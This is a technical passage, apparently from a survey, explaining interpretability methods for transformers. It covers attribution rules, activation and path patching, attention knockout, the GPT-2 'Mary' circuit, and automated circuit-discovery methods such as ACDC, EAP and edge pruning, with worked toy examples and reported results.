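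Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, also send relevance through the weights. Their method gives half to the values and half to the attention weights, and then passes the second half back through the softmax. For a position with score sᵢ and attention weight aᵢ, the rule is:

R(sᵢ) = sᵢ (R(aᵢ) − aᵢ Σⱼ R(aⱼ))

Of the 3.9, half (1.95) goes to B's content and half to the softmax. With a score of 5 and a weight of 0.974, only 5 × (1.95 − 0.974 × 1.95), or about 0.25, passes through the softmax to the score. The rule assigns the rest to a constant term. The 0.25 then splits equally between the query, which comes from the final A, and the key, which comes from the first A.

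AttnLRP therefore detects the match but gives it about a fifteenth of the credit. If either A were replaced with an unmatched token, the head's attention would spread evenly over the five positions and its contribution would fall from 3.9 to 0.8. AttnLRP undervalues the match because attention saturates near a weight of 1, and gradients have the same problem.

Another gap, according to *Revisiting LRP*, is that existing versions of LRP for transformers ignore positional encodings and so lose some relevance. That would be a problem for a previous-token head, which attends by position.

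### Information flow routes

The methods so far score input tokens. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, extract a graph of the connections that mattered, which is closer to a circuit. At each position, the vector y after an attention block or MLP is a sum of parts z₁, z₂ and so on: the residual stream, the MLP's output, or what one head moved from one token. A part's importance depends on how close it is to the whole:

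importance(zⱼ) = pⱼ / Σₖ pₖ, where pⱼ = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − zⱼ‖₁)

The bars with a subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The algorithm starts from the final vector, keeps all connections above a threshold, and repeats from the vectors at the other ends of those connections. It measures the residual stream's share of the contribution instead of fixing it at one half.

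On the Mary sentences, the routes through GPT-2 small consisted largely of the heads that Wang and colleagues had found. They also included several general-purpose heads that were active on nearly every sentence, even when all three names were different. Comparing the Mary sentences with those that had three different names removed these heads. The method took 5 seconds for 50 examples, compared with a reported 8 minutes for an automated search that uses activation patching. This speed made it practical to study ordinary text. In Llama 2 7B, almost all the previous-token heads were by far the most important in their layers.

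Ferrando and Voita describe the attention weights as "prediction-specific constants", so their routes, like rollout, don't show how those weights were determined. Importance is also calculated locally, regardless of what the next head reads. Suppose the previous-token head's output at each position is as large as the token's own embedding and occupies separate coordinates. The output and the embedding then each have an importance of 0.5 in the first layer, and C ends up on the route again.

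### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that whether AttnLRP does better than the older methods depends on the model. It should do better on every model if what the older methods lack is relevance through the attention weights. The paper used each method to explain models' choices between a singular and a plural verb in real sentences, and checked how highly the method ranked the verb's subject. A score of 1 means that the subject always came first. ALTI-Logit, in the first row, divides the logit among components and traces the attention part back to tokens, using a measure of closeness like that of Ferrando and Voita.

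| Method | Attention weights | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | Constant | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Relevance propagation | Constant | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| AttnLRP | Also receive relevance | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Gradient | No relevance rule | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Random scores | None | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The same methods performed best on larger versions of both models. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal, since the architectures are similar. The test also assumes that a model that picks the right verb does so because of the subject. The researchers left out rollout because earlier studies had found it inferior and it isn't tied to a particular output.

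Rollout is sometimes only slightly worse than other methods. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) compares methods on a model that answers questions about images, by first restoring the parts of the input each method rated most relevant and measuring how well the answer recovers. On correctly answered questions from one benchmark, rollout scored 0.541, information flow routes 0.542, AttnLRP 0.560 and the newer VTRACE 0.603. Rollout fell further behind AttnLRP when the test deleted the most relevant parts instead, but scored slightly higher than AttnLRP on a second version of the restoring test.

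Such small differences are hard to interpret because the tests may be unreliable. In *HiLRP* (2026), which covers 14 methods on 10 vision architectures, a common measure called faithfulness correlation was indistinguishable from noise wherever it could be computed. The paper also reports that no earlier method was reliable on every family of vision transformer.

### Why rollout remained popular for images

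Dosovitskiy and colleagues used rollout in the paper that introduced the vision transformer, to show which parts of a picture the model attended to. The method suits their design well. The label depends on the class token, so only that token's row of the rollout matrix matters. With 196 image patches, the row gives 196 scores. Arranging them in a 14-by-14 grid and enlarging it to the size of the picture produces a heat map to compare with the objects in view. Rollout has no built-in bias towards early tokens here because the model has no causal mask, and it needs only the attention weights from one forward pass.

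Rollout also did reasonably well in early tests. Chefer and colleagues measured how far each method's heat map overlapped with the outline of the labelled object. Rollout scored 55.4%, compared with 62.0% for their own method, 46.4% for raw attention and 32.9% for one standard form of relevance propagation. However, a map scores higher on this measure for covering the whole object, even if the model relies on only a small part of it.

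For a photograph of a dog and a cat, rollout gives the same map whether the class being explained is "dog" or "cat". Achtibat and colleagues add that its maps are noisy and show checkerboard patterns. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) still uses rollout for a vision transformer, on the grounds that it is the most direct readout of how attention routes information to the class token. The study does not apply rollout to Swin, a vision transformer that restricts attention to local windows. Swin averages its final vectors instead of using a class token, so it has no class-token row to turn into a heat map.

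## Tracing information flow by patching activations

Activation patching changes one activation inside the model and recomputes everything downstream, including later attention patterns. Methods based on attention weights mostly take those patterns as given, so they miss or underestimate how earlier heads shaped them.

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, describes an experiment with two prompts and three forward passes:

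1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and position with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower prompt.

If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Repeating the third run for other layers and positions shows where this information is. Researchers usually call the prompt that shows the behaviour the "clean" input and the other the "corrupted" input. They often measure the effect as a change in logit difference.

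Ablation is less specific than patching. An activation in the Colosseum prompt may encode that the text is in English, that it concerns a location, and that it names a particular landmark, and ablating the activation disrupts all of these. Heimersheim and Nanda point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) that patching can vary just one of them. Researchers can test for the landmark by swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in", or for the language by using activations from an Italian version of the prompt.

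We can try this on the worked example START A B C A, measuring the logit of B minus the logit of C. On the clean sequence, this difference is about 3.9. If we replace the first A with D, no token follows an A any more, so the induction head attends equally to all five positions. B and C each gain 0.8, and the difference is 0. If we then restore the previous-token head's clean output at B, B's key matches the final A again and the difference returns to 3.9. Patching the previous-token head at any other position has no effect, because its output there is the same in both runs.

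### Restoring and breaking

That experiment used denoising, which puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the clean one is necessary. In the example, noising the previous-token head's output at B reduces the difference from 3.9 to 0, so this output is necessary as well as sufficient.

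Heimersheim and Nanda stress that noising and denoising often give different results. When a behaviour needs two components together, noising either one disrupts it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. Suppose the corrupted sequence replaces the two As with different tokens, giving START D B C E. (Replacing both with D would recreate the pattern, and B would still be the right answer.) Restoring only the previous-token head's output at B does nothing, because the query comes from E and doesn't match. Restoring only the query does nothing either, because B's key still encodes D. In the clean run, however, corrupting either one brings the difference to 0.

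The opposite happens when components are redundant. If either of two heads can do the job alone, breaking one does not change the behaviour, but restoring either one brings it back.

Denoising also attributes the effects of earlier computation to late components. In START D B C E, restoring the induction head's output at the last position recovers the full 3.9, even though the head's query and key are both still corrupted, because the saved output already contains the result of the clean match. Successful restoration therefore identifies a cross-section of the circuit, and more of the circuit may lie upstream.

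### Following one edge

A restored activation can affect every later component that reads it. Path patching limits the effect to one edge. Wang and colleagues introduced it for their work on the Mary sentences, and their procedure has three stages:

1. Run the model on an original and a new input, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original input with one head's output (the sender's) replaced by its output on the new input, and hold all other heads at their original outputs. Record the query, key or value that the receiving head would now compute.
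3. Run the original input once more with only that query, key or value replaced, and let everything after the receiver respond.

Holding the other heads fixed removes every route that passes through a third head. Routes through MLPs still count, because the model recomputes those.

In the toy case, the corrupted sequence is the original input and the clean one supplies the sender's new output:

| Previous-token head's output at B | Logit of B minus logit of C |
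|---|---|
| Corrupted | 0 |
| Restored for all later components | 3.9 |
| Restored only for the induction head's key | 3.9 |
| Restored only for the induction head's value | 0 |

The value makes no difference because the OV circuit copies B's own token, whatever came before it. The query can't be the path because the model computes it at the final A, not at B. This leaves the key, so the two heads interact through K-composition. Attention rollout misses this interaction. It also assigns importance to C, even though replacing the copy of C at the final position with a copy of another token would leave the logit difference unchanged.

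Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths and used it on induction heads in a real two-layer attention-only model. They tested their account of which paths to these heads matter by feeding unrelated text through all the others. They scored the account on a scale where 0% is as inaccurate as assuming that the induction heads don't matter, and 100% means the same loss as the original model on every token.

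The simple two-head account scored 28.2%, not far from the 35% that Redwood's causal scrubbing study reported on a different selection of tokens. Letting the induction heads also read the relevant tokens through other first-layer heads raised the score to 48.6%, and letting them match on up to three recent tokens raised it to 55.2%.

To find what was still missing, the team looked for tokens on which the restricted model did worse than the original. Many were names, such as "Newport", that had occurred earlier in the text. One of the two induction heads also seems to copy tokens that tend to recur, regardless of what came before them, a behavior the team calls "parroting". Adding the paths for parroting brought the score to 73.5%.

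### Blocking attention

Attention knockout blocks one position from attending to another. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) set the chosen attention scores to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later positions. They wanted to find where information moves, whereas patching an activation tests where it is.

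One experiment used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple", and blocked attention from the last position to earlier ones in a few neighbouring layers at a time. In a 48-layer GPT-2 and in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, blocking attention to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45%. The last position apparently first collects information about what is being asked and then retrieves the answer from the subject.

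By that point the subject's vector already encodes many related facts, which Geva and colleagues traced mainly to early MLPs. The role of early MLPs may not hold for all models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs at the subject's last token.

Knockout only tests whether one position reads directly from another. In START A B C A, the prediction depends on the first A, but blocking the induction head's attention from the final A to the first A leaves the logit difference at about 3.9. This is because the first layer has already copied the first A's identity to B's position. Blocking B from reading the first A in that layer brings the difference to 0.

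The softmax also makes the size of the effect harder to interpret. If we block the final A from reading B, the remaining four positions get 0.25 of the attention each. C then gains 1 logit and B gains none, so the difference falls to −1 instead of 0. Crosbie and Shutova used knockout on induction heads in Llama-3-8B, and the same redistribution could account for some of the lost accuracy.

### The circuit behind "Mary"

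Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 small became the standard test case for these methods. They call the task indirect object identification, because the missing name is the person who receives something. The 26 heads fall into seven types, shown here for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to":

| Type | Heads | Attention | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" to first "John" | Record which token came before "went" |
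| Duplicate-token | 3 | Second "John" to first "John" | Signal that "John" is repeated, and where |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" to "went" | Provide the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Final "to" to second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Final "to" to "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Final "to" to "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
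| Backup name mover | 8 | Varies | Take over if the name movers are missing |

The team worked backwards from the output. They patched in activations from sentences with three unrelated names, one head at a time, first along the direct path to the logits, and found the name movers and the negative name movers. They then patched paths into the name movers' queries and found four S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John). Patching paths into the values of those heads identified two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads. Finally, the team patched paths into the induction heads' keys at "went" and found two previous-token heads, which repeats the toy experiment in a real model. They also looked for heads that affect the induction heads' queries, as pointer arithmetic would require, and found no significant effect.

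The induction heads have an unexpected job here. Ordinary induction would copy "went", but the circuit uses their output as evidence that "John" is repeated and as a pointer to where it first occurred. To separate the name from its position, Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads' output from sentences that changed one or both. The result was close to:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 p + 0.99 t

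Here p is 1 if the position signal gives the original position and −1 if it gives the other name's position. The name signal t is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name. The position signal therefore has a larger effect than the name signal. Patching altered positions into the induction and duplicate-token heads had at least 88% of the effect of patching them into the S-inhibition heads, so the position signal seems to come from these earlier heads. How an induction head encodes a position remained unclear.

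Ablating every head outside the circuit reduced the logit difference from 3.56 to 3.10, a faithfulness of 87%. Because the circuit detects the repeated name, it also suggested a way to cause errors, which was to add a sentence that repeated "Mary" as well. This addition made the model rank the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, while an extra "John" had no such effect.

The account is still incomplete, because the full model evidently has other ways to do the task. The team searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found some that produced a gap of up to 3.09 in logit difference.

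### Choosing the corrupted input

Patching can only find components that behave differently on the two inputs. Suppose we corrupt START A B C A by replacing the last A instead of the first, which gives START A B C D. The logit difference again falls to 0. But the previous-token head writes the same output at each position as it did in the original run, so patching it has no effect in either direction. Anyone who used only this pair of inputs would conclude that the head doesn't matter.

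Heimersheim and Nanda compare ways to change a sentence with the pattern "John and Mary … John", where the answer is "Mary". Changing it to "John and Mary … Mary" changes both the answer and its position, so patching traces both. Changing it to "Mary and John … Mary" changes the answer but keeps it in second place, so patching does not pick out heads that track only position. They recommend small changes like these for exploring a model. To confirm a proposed circuit, one should vary everything it is supposed to handle, for example by using three new names, and check that the behaviour persists when every component outside the circuit gets corrupted activations.

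An early version of patching, called causal tracing, creates the corrupted input by adding random noise to the token embeddings. This avoids the need for a second prompt but gives less control. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared adding noise with swapping in a different token on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which GPT-2 small continues with a number 88.1% of the time. When they corrupted the number with noise and fed the result through all the attention heads, the rate fell to 26.9%. When they used a different number instead, the rate stayed at 88.1%. The noise had disrupted heads that help recognise that the token is a number, while the swap affected only computations that depend on which number it is.

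Some apparent restorations come from the way the effect is measured. A model is often confident in the wrong answer on the corrupted input, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and improve the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately. They still prefer logit difference to probability, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it starts.

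### Components that compensate

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup name movers compensated. The negative name movers also became less negative.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported similar compensation in a larger language model. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, later components made up for about 70% of the lost effect, which usually leaves enough for a researcher to notice. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found compensation across several model families on ordinary training text. The compensation was incomplete on average, but it varied widely between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original effect. Part of it involves no backup component, because removing a head's output can shrink the final vector, and normalisation then scales up everything that remains.

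*The Hydra Effect* uses a toy model to show two ways that removing a contribution x could leave the output unchanged. In the first, a later component always adds −x, so x never reaches the output. In the second, which is the only one that counts as repair, the later component adds nothing until x is missing and then supplies it.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of the apparent repair in the Mary circuit resembles the first case. Some heads already oppose the name movers in the intact model, and they have less to oppose once the name movers are removed. But new contributions can also appear. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tests a Pythia model with 410 million parameters by removing, one at a time, ten heads that retrieve information from the context. The contribution of backup heads grew, while copy suppression fell almost to zero. Cutting only the direct paths from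 the retrieval heads to selected later heads did not trigger the backup response, so the backup heads seem to respond to a less direct effect of the removal.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes finding backup heads by removing the main heads first and seeing which others become more important. Ablating one head at a time in the intact model barely distinguished the eight known backup name movers from other heads, scoring 0.60 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing the name movers first raised the score to 0.94. This is less impressive than it looks, because Wang and colleagues had identified those eight heads by their effect after the same removal. Path patching straight to the logits avoids part of the problem of other heads compensating, because it holds them fixed.

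Even without backups, a head's effect may depend on what other heads are doing. Kadem and Zheng note that in such cases importance isn't a property of one component. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, measure this dependence by combining four runs:

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

Y(a, b) is the logit difference when an S-inhibition head outputs a and a name mover outputs b. Zero stands for the clean output, and u and v are replacements. T is zero if replacing the name mover's output has the same effect whatever the S-inhibition head outputs. Patching one head at a time generally leaves out two of the four runs, because the name mover recomputes its output whenever the S-inhibition head's output changes.

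In a typical experiment on GPT-2 small, T averaged 2.62% of the name mover's usual effect, although the largest single value was typically 17.4%. The effects of the two outputs are therefore nearly additive. However, the experiment fixes the name mover's output, so it does not test the S-inhibition heads' main function, changing where the name mover attends.

### Unnatural activations

A patched model may enter a state that no real input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves a simple case. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1, including the points (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9). Copying the first coordinate of (0.9, 0) into (0, 0.9) gives (0.9, 0.9), which is outside the circle, 1.27 from its centre. Such a state might produce the expected answer through a pathway the model never normally uses.

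One safeguard is to measure how far a patched activation lies from natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' responses, flags any that are more than about two standard deviations away. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether this distance identifies the harmful cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could become active after a patch, and switching them off showed which patches depended on them.

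On the same scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, two common distance measures never scored above 0.62 at identifying which successful patches had worked through a planted pathway, and they often did worse than chance. Scores for the measure that *reward-lens* uses ranged from 0.32 on one test with Qwen2.5-7B to 0.82 on another with GPT-2.

Liu and Chen's alternative forces neurons downstream of the patch back into the activation range they have on natural inputs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. This score was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. It fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

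They also applied the test to models without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one experiment on subject-verb agreement. The researchers had trained the patch in that experiment to produce the right answer while avoiding the directions that normally carry it. Ordinary patches copy an activation from another prompt and are not trained to produce the answer.

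## Searching for circuits automatically

Wang and colleagues found the 26 heads in their circuit by hand, using the results of each round of patching to decide what to patch next. This is slow even for GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) noticed that such projects tend to follow the same steps. Researchers pick a behaviour, prompts that elicit it and a metric, decide which parts of the model to treat as units, then patch repeatedly to remove whatever doesn't matter. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching, but a person still has to make the earlier choices and work out what the remaining components do.

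### The model as a graph

The nodes of the graph are the embedding, the attention heads, the MLPs and the output. Many versions give each head separate query, key and value nodes. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in the graph for GPT-2 small.

A circuit is a choice of which edges to keep. To run the circuit alone, one replaces whatever flows along every other edge with what flowed there on a corrupted input:

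input to v = Σᵤ [ iᵤᵥ zᵤ + (1 − iᵤᵥ) z′ᵤ ]

Here iᵤᵥ is 1 if the circuit includes the edge from u to v and 0 if not, zᵤ is the output of u in the current run, and z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted input. Keeping every edge gives the ordinary model, and keeping none gives the model's behaviour on the corrupted input. There are 2 to the power of 32,491 possible circuits, so every method has to search without testing them all.

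### ACDC

Conmy and colleagues' method, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), is a greedy search:

1. Start with the full graph G as the current circuit H, and choose a threshold τ.
2. Visit the nodes in order from the output back to the input.
3. At each node, remove one incoming edge and run the model again.
4. If D(G‖H without the edge) − D(G‖H) < τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise put it back. Then try the next edge.

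D is the KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's predicted probabilities Q are from the full model's probabilities P:

D(P‖Q) = Σₜ P(t) log(P(t) / Q(t))

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and D is 0 when the two agree exactly.

We can try this on START A B C A, with START D B C A as the corrupted input. The toy model has 12 edges: three into the output, three into the previous-token head and six into the induction head. The edges into each head go to its queries, keys and values. If τ is large enough to ignore negligible changes, ACDC keeps three edges, which form a chain from the embedding to the previous-token head's value, then to the induction head's key, then to the output. This chain is K-composition, which nobody had to specify in advance. But ACDC deletes the edges that carry the final A to the induction head's query and B to its value, because those tokens are the same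 in both inputs. It would keep both edges if the corrupted input were an unrelated text.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on induction in a real two-layer attention-only model, whose graph has 305 edges. They used 40 passages of 300 tokens and scored only the second B in patterns of the form "A B … A B". At one threshold, ACDC found two induction heads and a previous-token head, the same heads Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had identified by hand. It found them whether the removed edges carried zeros or corrupted activations. However, the results depended on the order in which ACDC visited heads within a layer, even though the numbering of heads is arbitrary.

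As a control, the team shuffled the model's weights within each layer, which destroys induction, and searched the shuffled model for circuits that reproduce the original model's predictions. Success would mean that a method can build a circuit the model doesn't have. All the methods did much worse on the shuffled model, but two older pruning methods still had some success when removed edges carried zeros.

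In GPT-2 small, ACDC also did well on prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model should prefer endings above 17. It kept 68 edges, all in the circuit people had already found. On the Mary sentences, however, ACDC missed the negative name movers unless the threshold was very small. When the goal was a high logit difference, it missed them entirely, because removing heads that work against the right answer increases that difference. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) have since adapted ACDC to images in *Seeing Through Circuits*.

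Redundant components cause another kind of error. Suppose two heads output a and b, and an MLP computes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If each head outputs either 0 or 1, the MLP acts as an OR gate, returning 1 if at least one head outputs 1. Suppose both heads output 1, and removing an edge sets its value to 0. Removing the first head's edge leaves the result at 1, so ACDC deletes it. Removing the second edge would then change the result to 0, so ACDC keeps it. The circuit therefore includes only one of two equivalent heads, and which one depends only on the search order.

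### Scoring all edges at once

ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these tests with a first-order approximation called edge attribution patching, or EAP:

EAP score of u → v = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ ∇ᵥL

L is the loss on the clean input, usually the negative of the metric, and ∇ᵥL is its gradient with respect to the input of v. The first factor depends only on the sender and the second only on the receiver, so one clean and one corrupted forward pass give all the first factors, and one backward pass gives all the second factors. Each edge's score is then a single dot product. The edges with the largest absolute scores form the circuit.

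The approximation can be poor. On a task about Python documentation, EAP scores explained only 27% of the variance in real patching effects and overestimated those effects about twofold. EAP still matched human-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, perhaps because finding a circuit only requires ranking the important edges near the top. Running ACDC on the edges EAP kept worked better than EAP alone.

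A bigger problem is that an edge can matter a lot even when the gradient is close to zero. In the OR gate, a small change to either head's output leaves the result at 1, so both gradients are exactly zero and EAP misses both heads. EAP also can't use KL divergence as its loss. The divergence between the unpatched model and itself is 0, its lowest possible value, so every gradient there is zero.

Hanna and colleagues' version, EAP-IG, uses integrated gradients, an older method for scoring input tokens. It averages the gradient at m points on the straight line from the corrupted input's embeddings s′ to the clean ones s:

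EAP-IG score of u → v = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(s′ + (k/m)(s − s′)), for k = 1 to m

They use m = 5. If the two heads' outputs in the OR gate rise together from 0 to 1 along this line, the gradient is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three. Each head gets a score with an absolute value of 0.4, so EAP-IG finds both.

Relevance patching, from Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keeps EAP's activation difference but replaces the gradient with a coefficient ρ from layer-wise relevance propagation:

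relevance-patching score of n = (z′ₙ − zₙ)ᵀ ρₙ

The backward pass that computes ρ treats certain quantities as constants, including the scale used in normalisation and the nonlinear factor inside each MLP. This removes much of the noise that builds up in a deep network's gradients. The team compared the method's scores for whole components with the results of real patching on 100 pairs of Mary-type sentences. The correlation for the MLPs of GPT-2 Large was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for the ordinary gradient version. The improvement for attention outputs was smaller.

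The paper's rule for attention also treats the attention weights as constants, so, like attention rollout, it misses K-composition. For START A B C A, corrupted to START D B C A, the estimated loss in logit difference from patching the edge between the previous-token head and the induction head's key is:

| Method | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Real patching | 3.9 |
| EAP | 0.6 |
| EAP-IG with five steps | 3.5 |
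| Relevance patching with constant attention weights | 0 |

EAP uses the gradient only at a match score of 5, where attention has nearly saturated. EAP-IG also uses gradients at scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, where attention is still sensitive to the score.

### Learning which edges to keep

These methods score each edge without considering which others will remain. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) choose all the edges together. They freeze the model's weights and let each iᵤᵥ in the graph formula take any value between 0 and 1, so that an edge can carry a mixture of clean and corrupted activations. Gradient descent then adjusts these values to keep the circuit's predictions close to the model's, while a penalty pushes most of the values to 0. Finally, they use a cutoff to round each value to 0 or 1.

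Edge pruning exactly recovered the circuits of two small transformers compiled from known programs. On a varied set of Mary-type sentences, it found a circuit that was as faithful as ACDC's but had 2.65 times fewer edges. Bhaskar and colleagues also applied it to CodeLlama-13B, which has about 3.9 million edges, on logic problems such as "(True and False) or True". A circuit of 1,464 edges answered 87.25% of problems correctly when the prompt included examples, compared with 89.25% for the full model. The run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 processors. The team could interpret only a small region of this circuit.

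A search that trains a circuit to match the model's output may build a mechanism instead of finding one, which is the worry behind the shuffled-weights test. One of the two methods that made progress on the shuffled model also learns which components to keep. Bhaskar and colleagues checked their circuits by removing one edge at a time. Every edge that mattered in the full model also mattered in the circuit, but some edges mattered only in the circuit, so they advise confirming any finding in the full model.

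The methods differ greatly in running time. Bhaskar and colleagues measured the times below for GPT-2 small on one H100, with circuits that keep 3.4% of the edges. KL is the circuit's divergence from the full model, so lower is better.

| Method | Passes | 200 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 1 forward per edge | 5.2 hours, KL 0.92 | Too slow to run |
| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward | 21 seconds, KL 3.47 | 3.4 hours, KL 3.78 |
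| EAP-IG, five steps | About 6 forward, 5 backward | Not compared | Not compared |
| Relevance patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | Not compared | Not compared |
| Edge pruning | Forward and backward in each of 3,000 training steps | 46 minutes, KL 0.25 | 51 minutes, KL 0.20 |

ACDC tests each edge once, so the number of passes grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, although Syed and colleagues describe its compute as exponential in the number of nodes. Each pass also takes longer in a larger model. At this size, both ACDC and EAP had a KL above 0.69, the value that choosing at random between the two names would give.

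### What counts as faithful

Early comparisons asked how many edges or heads a method shared with a circuit that people had found. Human-found circuits can be wrong, though, and a few missing edges can ruin a circuit that overlaps well. Hanna and colleagues instead measure faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here b is the full model's score on the clean input, b′ is its score on the corrupted input, and m is the circuit's score. A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model.

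On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. The gap was widest for subject-verb agreement and for naming a word's category. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP gave too little weight to the edge from the embedding to the first MLP. Approximation error still mattered on the Mary sentences, where faithfulness levelled off at about 0.6 for both methods but passed 0.8 for circuits based on real patching.

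The score also depends on the baseline. By this formula, Wang and colleagues' circuit scores 87% if the logit difference averages 0 on the corrupted sentences, as one would expect with unrelated names. If the corrupted sentences instead swap the two names and average −3.56, a circuit with the same logit difference scores 94%.

Replacing activations with zeros instead of corrupted activations changes the circuit's score and often the circuit itself. On the Python task, ACDC with corrupted activations found a circuit of 98 edges with a logit difference of 0.32, compared with 0.48 for the full model. With zeros and the same threshold, it kept 177 edges and the logit difference fell to −2.9. On the two compiled transformers, however, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly with zeros but did poorly with corrupted activations.

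The choice of metric matters just as much. A 37-edge circuit based on the human account of the Python task has a logit difference of −1.6, so it fails completely by that metric. ACDC found a very similar 34-edge circuit when it minimised KL divergence, and the larger, 98-edge one when it maximised logit difference. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Miller and colleagues also found that common faithfulness metrics are not robust to evaluation choices.

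### A common benchmark

The ranking of methods can also depend on circuit size. On the task about the years of a war, EAP did better than ACDC in very sparse circuits, although its circuits are often much less faithful elsewhere. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues present in *MIB* (2025), therefore tests each method at many circuit sizes. A method's score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against the number of edges. Researchers can develop methods on a public test set, but the official ranking uses a private one, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test.

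A competition later that year used this benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports particular success with two strategies, combining the results of several methods and filtering out components whose contribution to the behaviour was unstable. Neither should help much if single methods reliably found the right edges, so their success suggests that a good part of a typical circuit is noise.

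### Is the circuit unique?

A perfect faithfulness score doesn't determine which circuit is the right one. In the OR gate, a circuit with only the first head and a circuit with only the second both score 1, and no amount of more data on the same prompts would favour either. Faithfulness and small size therefore don't make the circuit identifiable in the statistical sense.

Something similar seems to happen in real models. Bhaskar and colleagues ran edge pruning on GPT-2 small with 12 random seeds for each of three tasks. The circuits were about equally faithful and sparse. But when the team compared pairs of circuits, the edges found in both made up only 50 to 70% of all the edges in the two combined. Two circuits of the same size would therefore share roughly 67 to 82% of their edges. Some of the variation may come from edges that barely matter, and some from real redundancy in the model.

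EAP-IG circuits also change markedly when the prompts express the same task in different words, according to work by Méloux and colleagues that Anani and colleagues cite. However, low overlap doesn't prove that two circuits work differently. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming a capital's country with one for naming a word's category. The circuits had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't capture this difference.

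### Certified stability

Anani and colleagues designed a way to guarantee that small changes to the prompts won't change the circuit. It works with any search method:

1. Make a random subset of the prompts by deleting each one with probability p.
2. Run the search on the subset, and repeat with 1,000 random subsets.
3. Keep an edge if more than a share τ of the runs include it, and reject it if more than τ exclude it. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

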